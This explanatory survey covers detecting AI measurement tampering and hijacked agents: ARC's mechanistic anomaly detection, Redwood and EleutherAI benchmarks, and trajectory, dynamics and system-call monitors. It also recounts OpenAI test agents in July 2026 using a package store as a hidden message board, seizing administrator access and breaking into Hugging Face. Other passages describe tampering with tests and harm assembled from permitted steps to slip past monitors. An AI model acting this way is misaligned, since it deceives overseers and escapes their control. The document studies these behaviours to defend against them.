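Andres Freund could time the infected login with his own tools, which Jia Tan did not control. People who oversee an AI system may have no independent check if the system can alter every sensor that monitors its work. *Measurement tampering* means interfering with several measurements at once so that they show a success that did not happen. For example, a coding model rewarded when its program passes tests might change the tests instead of fixing the program.

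The standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a model to predict what the vault's cameras would show after each of many possible plans, and chooses a plan after which the diamond still appears to be there. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave a photograph of it in front of the cameras. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, posed this problem in a December 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

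If a thief replaces a diamond with a photograph that looks identical on camera, the camera picture is equally likely with or without the theft. Its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of the recorded readings that Stuxnet played back at Natanz, so comparing it with earlier pictures does not reveal the theft. But to predict correctly that the cameras will still show a diamond after the theft, the model has to take the photograph into account. Evidence of the tampering may therefore be in the model's internal calculations, even though its output does not show it.

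### Success for the usual reason

In November 2022, Paul Christiano of ARC proposed looking for that evidence with *mechanistic anomaly detection*. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the plan, which he developed with Mark Xu. Overseers first collect trusted cases, where they are sure nobody tampered with the cameras. They then find an explanation for how the model's internal activity leads it to predict a diamond in those cases. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, the monitor checks whether the same explanation holds and raises an alarm if it does not.

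Normally, the diamond looks the same from one video frame to the next because light is reflecting off the same stable object. If a thief swaps it for a perfect-looking fake between two frames, the picture still does not change, but now because the thief copied the diamond's appearance.

In ARC's notation, *f*(*x*) is some property of the model's output in situation *x*, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. In the trusted cases, *f* varies around an average, E[*f*]. For a new situation *x*\*, the monitor estimates how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the causes that explain the variation in the trusted cases. The part those causes don't explain is a little like a residual.

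Ordinary anomaly detection checks whether a situation is unusual. Under ARC's proposal, an alarm should be raised when the model handles a situation in a new way, even if the situation looks familiar, but not when it handles an unusual situation in the usual way. This is close to the distinction between a rare backup and one that does not fit its stated cause. However, ARC had no precise definition of an "explanation", and thought it might be impossible to find explanations for a large model. Most experiments have used simpler statistical methods instead.

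### Distance from normal activations

One such method records the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes, on trusted cases. The monitor calculates their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. A new case with activations *x* then has the *Mahalanobis distance*

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For a single activation, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several activations, it also depends on whether they vary together in the usual way.

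Suppose that one activation reflects whether the model expects a diamond in the vault, and another whether it expects a diamond in the picture. (Real activations rarely have such clear meanings.) In trusted cases the two have a correlation of 0.8, because a diamond in the vault usually appears in the picture. If *a* and *b* are their deviations from average in standard deviations, the formula becomes

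d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) ÷ 0.36

| Case | Vault, *a* | Picture, *b* | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Share of trusted cases at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually clear view of the real diamond | +2 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 11% |
| Photograph in front of the camera | −1 | +1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.7% |

The last column assumes that the activations follow a bell curve. In the second case, each activation is only one standard deviation from its average, but the combination is unusual because the model predicts that the picture will show a diamond that isn't there. An alarm threshold of 3 would catch this case and flag about 1% of trusted cases.

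Researchers usually score such detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a random bad case looks more suspicious than a random good one, as in the comparison of detectors at SWaT and WADI. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 catches only about 41% of bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 10 out of a million actions are harmful, it raises about four true alarms and 10,000 false ones.

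### Redwood Research's four datasets

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the first public benchmark. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of text examples in which several measurements could all be wrong at once.

| Dataset | Real success | Measurements | Example of a false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "Diamond" object in a list | Greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed contents of the list | The program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and fakes the other two readings |
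| Generated stories | An AI in a story earns a set profit | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and reviews transactions | The AI plans a fake bank website and fake business partners |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has happy emotions, predictions and film references | Other edits add similar features |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description says | Test results | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests try only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

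Each dataset has a trusted part, made of simple examples without tampering, and a harder untrusted part. The researchers trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn these models into tampering detectors without labels showing which successes in the untrusted part were false.

The method that did best on most of the datasets uses examples of failed tampering, in which the measurements disagree, as when somebody fakes one camera's picture but not the other's. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the model's activations on trusted examples from those on untrusted examples with conflicting measurements. They then applied the probe to examples in which every measurement showed success. They hoped that successful tampering would produce activations similar to those of failed tampering,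 even though its measurements agreed.

On the diamond programs, this probe had an AUROC of 0.93, and a second probe, trained to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, had 0.91. Both did about as well on kinds of action left out of their training. Using only unlabelled scores from the first probe, the researchers could set a threshold that let through 3.8% of false successes. If the scores for real and false successes followed bell curves of equal width, that threshold would also flag more than a third of the real successes.

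Roger and colleagues compared their methods with a probe trained on the true answers, which shows roughly how much the activations could reveal. For the diamond programs, they write in one place that no method came close to this probe's performance and in another that four did. On the stories, the first probe did best but fell well short of the one trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. The first probe also beat simple methods on the text task, but none of the new methods beat them on function correctness. On that task, a wrong function often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, so conflicting test results are weak evidence of tampering. The model also predicted the test results poorly.

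The best probe stopped working on one variant of the stories, in which the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. It had apparently learned to recognise tampering that the auditor would notice, which excludes successful fakes.

The diamond test also left out cases in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have shown success even without the diamond. These cases made up half of the programs the researchers generated. The researchers wrote or commissioned all the tampering themselves, and no AI system was trying to avoid detection.

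### EleutherAI's Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, another non-profit research group, trained "quirky" language models to answer as accurately as they can when the prompt names Alice, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it names Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. A detector learns from Alice's answers alone and then has to flag Bob's. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used the Mahalanobis distance for this, with a detector fitted to Alice's easy questions and tested on hard ones.

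With only two names, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the prompt did not contain "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names missing from the trusted data. This made detection harder on most tasks. They tested Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC of the detectors given only trusted data, with the best detector's score in brackets.

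| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00), quirk not learned | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58), quirk not learned |
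| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56), quirk not learned |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57), quirk not learned |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Detection was good on arithmetic but erratic on the other tasks. The best scores also overstate how well detection would work in practice, because picking the best detector for each task required knowing the answers.

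Three of Llama's low scores come from tasks where the model never learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no unusual behaviour for the detectors to find. The model did learn to do this on populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did poorly.

Mistral had the opposite problem on modular addition. It had not properly learned Bob's rule, yet the detectors could still tell Bob's prompts from Alice's. They were probably responding to the kind of name in the prompt, and may have done so on other tasks too. One of the study's more encouraging results is that the Mahalanobis detector worked on Mistral even without a visible difference in the output, as a solution to the diamond problem must. Its average AUROC was 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, and 0.79 where their answers would differ. This result is harder to interpret because the detector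 may have detected Bob's name instead of his method.

Adding more detectors of the same kind would help little. Across tasks and network layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of another activation-based detector and at 0.99 with those of a third. Scores from detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of detector did not improve the results. An earlier EleutherAI report, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, also found that methods based on the model's mechanisms did not consistently beat those that used only activations.

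### Testing which cases depend on the same mechanism

The method that Keenan, Leckie and Erfani present in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to ARC's idea of a shared reason. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, they measure how much better or worse the model predicts its own original output for the new case and for a set of trusted cases. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, the same changes should disturb both, so their errors should rise and fall together. A new case is suspicious if its errors correlate weakly with those of the trusted cases.

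Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. In the harder test, the model replied with a hostile sentence whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55, the best of the other activation-based detectors had 0.76, and the new method had 0.98. Another weakness of activation-based detectors in general is that training can change a model's activations without changing its behaviour.

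The hostile sentence is much easier to detect than a false picture of a diamond, because anyone reading the output would notice it. A test on EleutherAI's addition task is closer to the diamond problem, since Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The method separated them perfectly, but this version of the task had only two names, and its test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues' best detectors had already scored perfectly on addition under stricter conditions.

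The new method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on a model with two billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Checking a million actions a day would take about 140 high-end processors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and sending only suspicious cases to the new method. If the fast detector flagged 1% of cases, three processors would be enough for both stages. Each of their language-model tests used 313 harmless cases, too few to measure the very low false-alarm rates needed when harm is rare.

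### Harmless cases that look anomalous

Suppose a thief arrives with a new kind of drill and the AI stops the thief with a defence it has never used before. The diamond is safe, but the model may predict this in a way that it didn't use in the trusted cases. ARC proposes judging how the model handles a situation instead of how strange the situation is. That works only if the monitor can tell a new defence from a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and nobody has shown how to do this in general.

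Roger and colleagues offer another way to tell honest plans from tampering plans. If an AI carries out only half of an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show an empty vault. If it carries out only half of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while another shows none. A monitor could therefore look for plans that would produce conflicting pictures if they partly failed. But this check could also flag an honest AI that is defending the cameras against a thief's tampering, because a partial failure of that defense would produce conflicting pictures too.

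The Redwood datasets test the objection fairly directly, because their untrusted parts mix unfamiliar real successes with false ones. The probes did reasonably well on the diamond programs and poorly on function correctness. Keenan and colleagues found in their image experiments that the method also picked out harmless pictures of an unfamiliar kind, with an AUROC of up to 0.94 when the pictures were very different from the training images. They count this as a success because they want to find unfamiliar inputs too, but it would cause false alarms in a monitor meant to detect harm.

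Trusted data can also leave out much of a system's ordinary work, especially if people can verify only easy cases. In Johnston and colleagues' science questions, an extreme and unintended example, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Many detectors on Llama scored below 0.5, meaning that Alice's honest answers looked stranger than Bob's. The population questions had a similar reversal, yet detection on Mistral remained good, so a narrow trusted set does not always prevent good detection.

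One remedy is to let the detector also learn from current activity. A detector that used unlabelled test data had an AUROC of 0.98 on Mistral's sentiment task, compared with 0.76 for the best detector that had seen only trusted data. But current activity may include tampering, and a detector that learns to treat tampering as normal has been conditioned. Keenan and colleagues measured a related effect in an image model by adding backdoored examples to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of one version of their method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding examples with a different backdoor had almost no effect.

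### One mechanism for good and bad behaviour

The hardest objection to mechanistic anomaly detection is that a model may use the same mechanism when it behaves well and when it does harm. Suppose an AI system guards the diamond honestly only to earn more freedom, then steals the diamond once it has enough. In both cases it chooses the action that best serves its long-term aim, so the monitor might not detect anything unusual in the reasons for the theft.

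ARC replies that different things would vary inside the model. In the trusted cases, the system has always decided to be honest, and its outputs change only because its beliefs about the world change. When it turns against its overseers, its decision to be honest changes. If the monitor detects this, the overseers can shut the system down and retrain it on that case, although ARC accepts that in some situations a single harmful act, or even the shutdown, could be catastrophic.

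None of these experiments tests that reply. The researchers trained the quirky and backdoored models to switch between two kinds of behaviour on a cue, which probably encourages separate mechanisms. In the Redwood datasets, people designed the tampering. Llama's results on the population task come closest to what would be expected if the objection is right, because the model answered differently for Alice and Bob and no detector did much better than chance. The two kinds of answer may have shared most of their internal mechanisms, or the detectors may have been too crude to find the difference.

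## Detectors trained on normal agent behaviour and environment responses

A company that uses an AI agent over the internet usually cannot read the model's activations, so it cannot use the detectors that EleutherAI and others tested. It can still record what the agent does and what happens on its own computers. Researchers have designed two kinds of detector that use these records. *Sequence detectors* learn which series of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file or sending an email) are normal for a task. *Dynamics detectors* learn how the environment responds to actions, and look for effects that no recorded action explains.

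Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy a shared folder. If the log shows that the agent also opened the payroll folder, a sequence detector could flag that call because tidying does not require it. If the log shows only the tidying but the payroll folder changes at the same time, a dynamics detector could flag the change.

### Which steps belong to a task

Unlike a mail program, an agent gets a different job with every request, so the detector has to take the task into account. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 tasks, each paired with a good plan. Some plans, from the Galileo collection, are lists of plain-English steps for businesses such as banks and phone companies. Others, from the AgentAlign collection, are lists of structured tool calls.

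The network compresses the task into 128 numbers. It then reads the plan's steps in order, compresses them into another 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the steps from these. Training reduces the sum

max(0, D(task, own plan) − D(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5 × rebuilding error

where D is the distance between two sets of 128 numbers. The first part is zero only when a task lies closer to its own plan than to another task's plan, by a margin of at least 1. The second part shrinks as the network learns how good plans usually run. A plan for the wrong task should therefore lie far from the task, and a plan with a strange step should be hard to rebuild.

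Simpler methods average all the steps of a plan and check whether the average is unusual. In a 20-step plan, one bad step contributes only a twentieth of the average, so the check can miss it.

### What an F1 score measures

Advani reports F1 scores of 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. *F1* combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of anomalies that the detector catches:

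F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Across both collections, precision was 0.94, recall 0.91 and F1 0.92. F1 fell to 0.82 without the reconstruction error and to 0.75 without the comparison of task and plan.

A detector that flags almost nothing has a low F1 because its recall is low, but one that flags everything can score surprisingly well if anomalies are common. In this test, 836 of the 1,836 plans were anomalies, so flagging every plan would give a precision of 0.46, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.63. Two of the standard methods Advani tried had a lower F1.

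The network's main advantage is speed. It checks a plan in 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 600 for Gemini Flash 1.5, an older Google language model that scored 0.95 as a judge of the same plans. The network does worse on long plans because it compresses every plan, whatever its length, into 128 numbers. Its F1 is 0.96 for plans of two to five steps and 0.87 for those of eleven or more.

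Advani does not give a false-alarm rate, but the published figures imply one of about 4.9%. A recall of 0.91 means about 761 true alarms, so a precision of 0.94 means about 49 false alarms, out of 1,000 good plans in the test. The table applies this rate to a million runs in which one in 10,000 is harmful. Alerts from OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents suggest a base rate no higher than roughly this.

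| | Advani's test | One harmful run in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,836 | 1,000,000 |
| Anomalous or harmful runs | 836 | 100 |
| True alarms | 761 | 91 |
| False alarms | 49 | about 49,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 94% | 0.2% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.004 |

For half the alarms to be real at this base rate, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. A test with 1,000 good plans is too small to show that, because even if the detector had raised no false alarms, its true rate could still have been as high as 0.3%.

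### Training on examples of anomalies

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on anomalous runs as well as normal ones. They began with successful runs from 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming and web browsing. For each run, they changed one step and had a language model write a plausible continuation. This gave them 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous, and they knew where each error was. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on these runs and set aside a tenth for testing.

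The trained model had a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%, with an average F1 for the normal and anomalous classes of 82%. It found the exact step where the run went wrong and roughly described the error in 54% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for models without this training. When the researchers left out one kind of task during training and tested the model on it, F1 was 83%, almost as high as with full training, but the model located only 38% of the errors.

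Liu and colleagues do not report how long a check takes. Their detector runs at fixed intervals, so the delay before it finds an anomaly depends partly on how many steps the agent takes between checks. When the detector finds an anomaly, it stops the agent and returns it to the step before the error. Going back a step is useful for a mistake in a calculation, but it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

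### Mistakes without a cover story

Most of the anomalies in these tests are mistakes. A third of the anomalies in the TrajAD data are task failures, such as faulty reasoning or invalid parameters. Another third are loops and detours, and in the rest the agent carries on although the task is finished or impossible. For the synthetic part of the Trajectory Guard test, Advani asked GPT-5 to insert steps that were logically inconsistent with the rest of the plan. In one telecoms plan, it added the step "Search for new applications to download".

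An agent hiding a harmful action would choose steps that suit the task. The scores show that the detectors can find steps that don't suit the task, but neither test measures how often they would catch an agent that was hiding its actions this way. Recall would probably be lower for such an agent.

Advani also tested the network on 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark that is closer to deliberate harm, and it flagged 86% of them. But the test included no normal runs from the same source. The network may have flagged the runs because their format was unfamiliar, in which case it would have flagged harmless runs too.

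A detector can also learn how a data set was made instead of what an attack looks like. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations, including those of TrajAD and Trajectory Guard. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and only one evaluation included attackers who adapted to the detector. The researchers then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs in which some agents follow instructions planted by an outsider. One that read the full text of each run had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999. But by an accident of how the data were generated, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs and only 5% of the attacked ones, and many other words gave similar clues.

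Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed close to chance on AgentDojo, a second benchmark of hijacked agents, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. New tools caused problems even within AgentDrift. Hiding all tool names from a detector that reads the sequence of calls raised its false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solved this problem. A company that regularly gives its agents new tools would need a similar fix.

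Normal behaviour may also take several forms. A single agent working step by step behaves very differently from a team of agents debating an answer, though both may be harmless. *Skynet* (2026) therefore describes a detector that learns several patterns of normal work from harmless runs alone and scores a new run by its distance from them. This should reduce false alarms for unusual but legitimate work, but it also gives a disguised harmful run more patterns to resemble.

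### Scoring the environment's response

A dynamics detector gives each step the score

score = −log p(s′ | s, a)

where s is the state of the environment before the step, a is the recorded action and s′ is the state afterwards. The score is near zero if the model expected the outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less probable. The examples below use natural logarithms.

Suppose an agent works on a file server, and the log shows that it moved three files from the inbox to the archive. The model has learned from many earlier moves what the server usually looks like a minute after such a move.

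| State of the server after the move | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three more files in the archive, nothing else changed | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Three more files in the archive, search index rebuilt | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| No change, because somebody had a file open | 0.0099 | 4.6 |
| Anything else | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

This time the three files are in the archive, but all staff can now read the payroll folder. That outcome belongs in the last row and scores 9.2, above the alarm threshold of 7, so the monitor flags it. Moving files does not change who can read another folder, so something must have happened that is not in the log.

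The probability in the formula is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so a high score alone does not show harm. An administrator may have changed the folder. If administrators make such changes in one minute out of 200 and the monitor has no record of their actions, the change has a probability of 0.005 and a score of only 5.3, too low for an alarm. Adding the administrators' log to the recorded actions would make a change that the log does not explain stand out again.

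Suppose instead that the agent's log had included the command to give all staff access to the payroll folder. The model might then have given the change a probability of 0.98 and a score of 0.02, although the harm would have been the same. A dynamics detector only checks whether the recorded actions explain what happened, so a separate check is needed to judge whether those actions were acceptable.

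The score also depends on what the state includes. If the server gives each temporary file a random six-digit name, any particular name has a probability of one in a million. Its score of 13.8 is higher than the payroll change's, but that score isn't evidence of harm. The monitor should leave such names out of the state or compare the score with the usual score for that action. Even with a well-chosen state and an accurate model, the outcome in the last row of the table occurs on one harmless step in 10,000, so a million steps a day would produce about 100 false alarms.

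### From simulated robots to language-model agents

Dynamics detectors come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, often in a simulation. An agent trained in one environment can fail badly when the environment changes, for instance when a robot's motor weakens. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) presents tests that detect such changes from errors in a model's predictions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) used several models, each trained on a different sample of the data, to predict a range of possible next states. Disagreement between the models indicates that the prediction is uncertain. This method detected severe disturbances better than the earlier methods they compared it with. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider,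 Roscher and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty of telling unsafe unfamiliar events from harmless ones.

More recent work has refined how the monitor turns prediction errors into alarms. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) learns which next states are normal and sets the alarm threshold for a chosen level of confidence. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), which concerns robots, divides each error by the uncertainty that the model predicted. An error of 8 counts as eight standard deviations if the model predicted a standard deviation of 1, but as only two if it predicted 4. This avoids alarms about outcomes that nobody could predict, but it also makes the monitor less sensitive wherever the predicted uncertainty is high.

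*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the errors of learned models usually rise late in a run, which can set off an alarm even if an anomaly has had no effect. On the file server, a monitor should therefore compare the hundredth step of a run with the hundredth step of earlier runs, not with their average step.

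The anomalies used to test these detectors tend to be conspicuous. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an average over each run and a measure of similarity to the training data, yet it matched or beat more elaborate detectors with about 600 times less computation. This is useful for detecting faults with little computation. But if a simple average reveals most of the test anomalies, the tests are weak evidence that a detector would catch an agent that deliberately keeps its averages normal.

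Language-model agents need a different kind of dynamics model, because their environment consists of files, programs and web pages. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a machine-learning program will print before anyone runs it, including whether it will crash. These predictions are meant to help choose experiments, but a monitor could also compare them with the real output. A whole computer is harder to predict than one program. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the computer's state may be too large to describe in a single prompt, so the description can omit the detail that determines what happens next.

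Some researchers propose using such models to check an action before the agent carries it out. *False Prophets* (2026) shows that a wrong prediction can let a harmful action through. Comparing the prediction with the actual result would reveal the mistake, but only after the action had done its damage.

### Logs from the operating system

Looking for unexplained effects requires a record separate from the agent's own account, such as one from the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that matches a model's written output with the system calls that follow. It checks which program started which, how soon a call came after the output, and whether the two contain the same file names, web addresses or commands. A system call without a match may be the kind of unexplained effect that a dynamics detector looks for.

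King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much such records add. They ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4,047 sessions and recorded its system calls, the conversation and the descriptions of its tools. In some sessions, a tampered tool did harm while appearing to do its job. In others, a document or the user's request led the agent to do something harmful. The table gives average AUROCs for ten detectors.

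| Type of attack | Conversation and tool descriptions | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret data copied into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| False entries in an audit log | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Misleading references in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The secret copying is almost invisible in the conversation because the agent neither reads nor copies the data there. Misleading references, by contrast, change what the agent reads and writes but hardly affect its system calls. The figure for audit logs is based on only 11 attacks.

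These results support using a second channel more than they support dynamics detectors, because none of the ten detectors predicted the next state. King and colleagues gave their detectors labelled examples of attacks. Four used totals, such as the number of files opened, and the other six were language models that read a text version of the records. The attacks were also hard to separate from normal work on any one measure. A typical malicious session matched a typical harmless one on each of the most useful system-call measures, and the two kinds of session differed mainly in their highest values. Standard rules from Falco, a free security tool, did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57.

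Totals can also reflect the software around the agent. When King and colleagues tested their detectors on a different agent, one detector's performance fell to 0.66, mainly because the first agent always wrote temporary files and the second often did not. All the detectors score a session after it has ended, so they can help an investigator but cannot prevent a leak.

### Harm made of permitted steps

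Suppose a company lets an agent read invoices, update suppliers' bank details and send payments. The agent could steal money just by replacing a supplier's account number and paying the next invoice. It has permission for both steps and regularly takes them in honest work. The log is complete, so a dynamics model would predict the resulting payment.

This is a structural limit on any monitor that measures departure from permitted behaviour. If it checks steps against a list of what the agent may do, harm made entirely of permitted steps never triggers it. A statistical monitor can do better if harmful runs combine those steps in unusual ways. Its likelihood ratio for a whole run is the product, over all the steps, of

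P(step | earlier steps, harmful) ÷ P(step | earlier steps, harmless)

If a harmful agent takes every step as often as an honest agent would in the same situation, each of these ratios is 1, and so is their product. The same happens when an attacker controls all of a plant's sensors. *AgenticOS* (2026) similarly points out that system calls such as opening a file, reading it and connecting to another computer are neutral on their own, but a program that can combine them freely can do far more than its task requires.

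In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that recent models were better than earlier ones at getting past monitors that have access only to the models' actions.

The purpose of the steps may still reveal the harm. Suppose that bank details change before 2% of honest payments and before every fraudulent one, and that one payment in 100,000 is fraudulent. A change of details multiplies the odds of fraud by 50, but they are still about 2,000 to 1 against. The monitor then looks for a letter in which the supplier asked for the change. If 99% of honest changes have such a letter and fraudulent ones never do, a missing letter multiplies the odds of fraud by another 100, to about 20 to 1 against. These odds justify a telephone call to the supplier, which would settle most cases.

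Some detectors automate parts of this check. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces each detail of a tool call to the user's request or the earlier call that supplied it, and treats a detail from an unknown source as hostile. For example, a new account number should come from the supplier. *AgenticOS* proposes judging each external effect against the declared purpose of the task.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. When Abbasi and colleagues tested its instructions with the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, where the detectors trained on AgentDrift were close to chance. Checking the purpose of actions therefore worked much better there than learning what attacks look like in another data set. But if 2% of runs were attacks, fewer than one alarm in ten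 would be real. The test also involved agents that outsiders had hijacked, whose new goals often had nothing to do with the user's request. Checking purpose is less effective when the task is as broad as "reduce our costs", because many actions could serve it.

The time of day is less useful, because an agent can make a payment at any hour. The order of steps can reveal more. A supplier that changes banks normally keeps its new account, so bank details that change just before a payment and change back just after it don't fit that explanation. An agent could avoid this mismatch by leaving the new details in place, but the supplier would then miss later payments too.

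The combined effect is the hardest to disguise, because removing it would also remove the harm. In the payment example, the real supplier eventually complains that nobody has paid. In a subtler case, an agent choosing between two equally good suppliers secretly picks one of them 60% of the time instead of 50%. Each choice is defensible on its own, but after *n* choices the favoured supplier's share has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √*n*, so the expected excess of 0.1 reaches three standard errors after 225 choices.

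That calculation works only because the two suppliers are known to be equally good. If the favoured one might be slightly better, an honest agent could also pick it 60% of the time, and the count would prove nothing without an independent comparison of prices and quality. The evidence also arrives late, after hundreds of orders in this case and perhaps a month after the theft in the other. When harm takes a single irreversible step, such as publishing a secret, the combined effect may become visible too late to prevent it.

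## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A detector helps only if somebody runs it on the right records and acts on what it finds. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had been noticing odd behaviour by its agents since May, but they dealt with each sign separately.

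OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, gives the fullest account of the operator's side. METR, an AI-testing organisation, worked with Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. METR did not check OpenAI's account of its detection and response, which were outside the investigation's scope.

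### Warning signs from May to July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and fetched software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network.

Agents had already used the store as a message board during training. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

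| Date | What people or monitors saw | Normal activity it resembled | Explanation or decision at the time | Incongruity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Fetching packages, or browsing in runs that allowed it | None that OpenAI reports | A package store should not contain requests between agents |
| 27 June | A port sweep (a search for machines that accept connections) in the research network | The hacking that the test asks for | It came from ExploitGym, and the run need not stop | The test did not call for attacks on OpenAI's network |
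| 4–5 July | The package store stopped working | Overload of a busy service | Agents had taken control of the store, so OpenAI repaired it | Fetching packages does not require new administrator accounts |
| 11–13 July | Weak signals from several Hugging Face security tools | Automatic processing of users' datasets | Nobody raised the alerts' severity enough | Processing a dataset does not require passwords for other systems |
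| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests from the package store's accounts | Routine traffic between internal services | A problem with an ExploitGym run, with no known link to Hugging Face | Distributing packages does not normally involve such requests |

The responders to the alert of 27 June correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run, even though a hacking test explains only why an agent attacks something, not why it attacks its operator's network.

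Suppose agents scan for open services in 60% of honest ExploitGym runs and in 90% of runs that go out of bounds. A scan then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If agents scan machines other than their assigned target in 1% of honest runs and 80% of out-of-bounds runs, a scan of those machines has a ratio of 80. The monitor needs a list of the machines that belong to the task, which the operator can supply in advance.

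After the outage, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes to the store. They took the store offline, blocked the flaw that the agents had used and put a rebuilt one into service on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had found it on 27 June.

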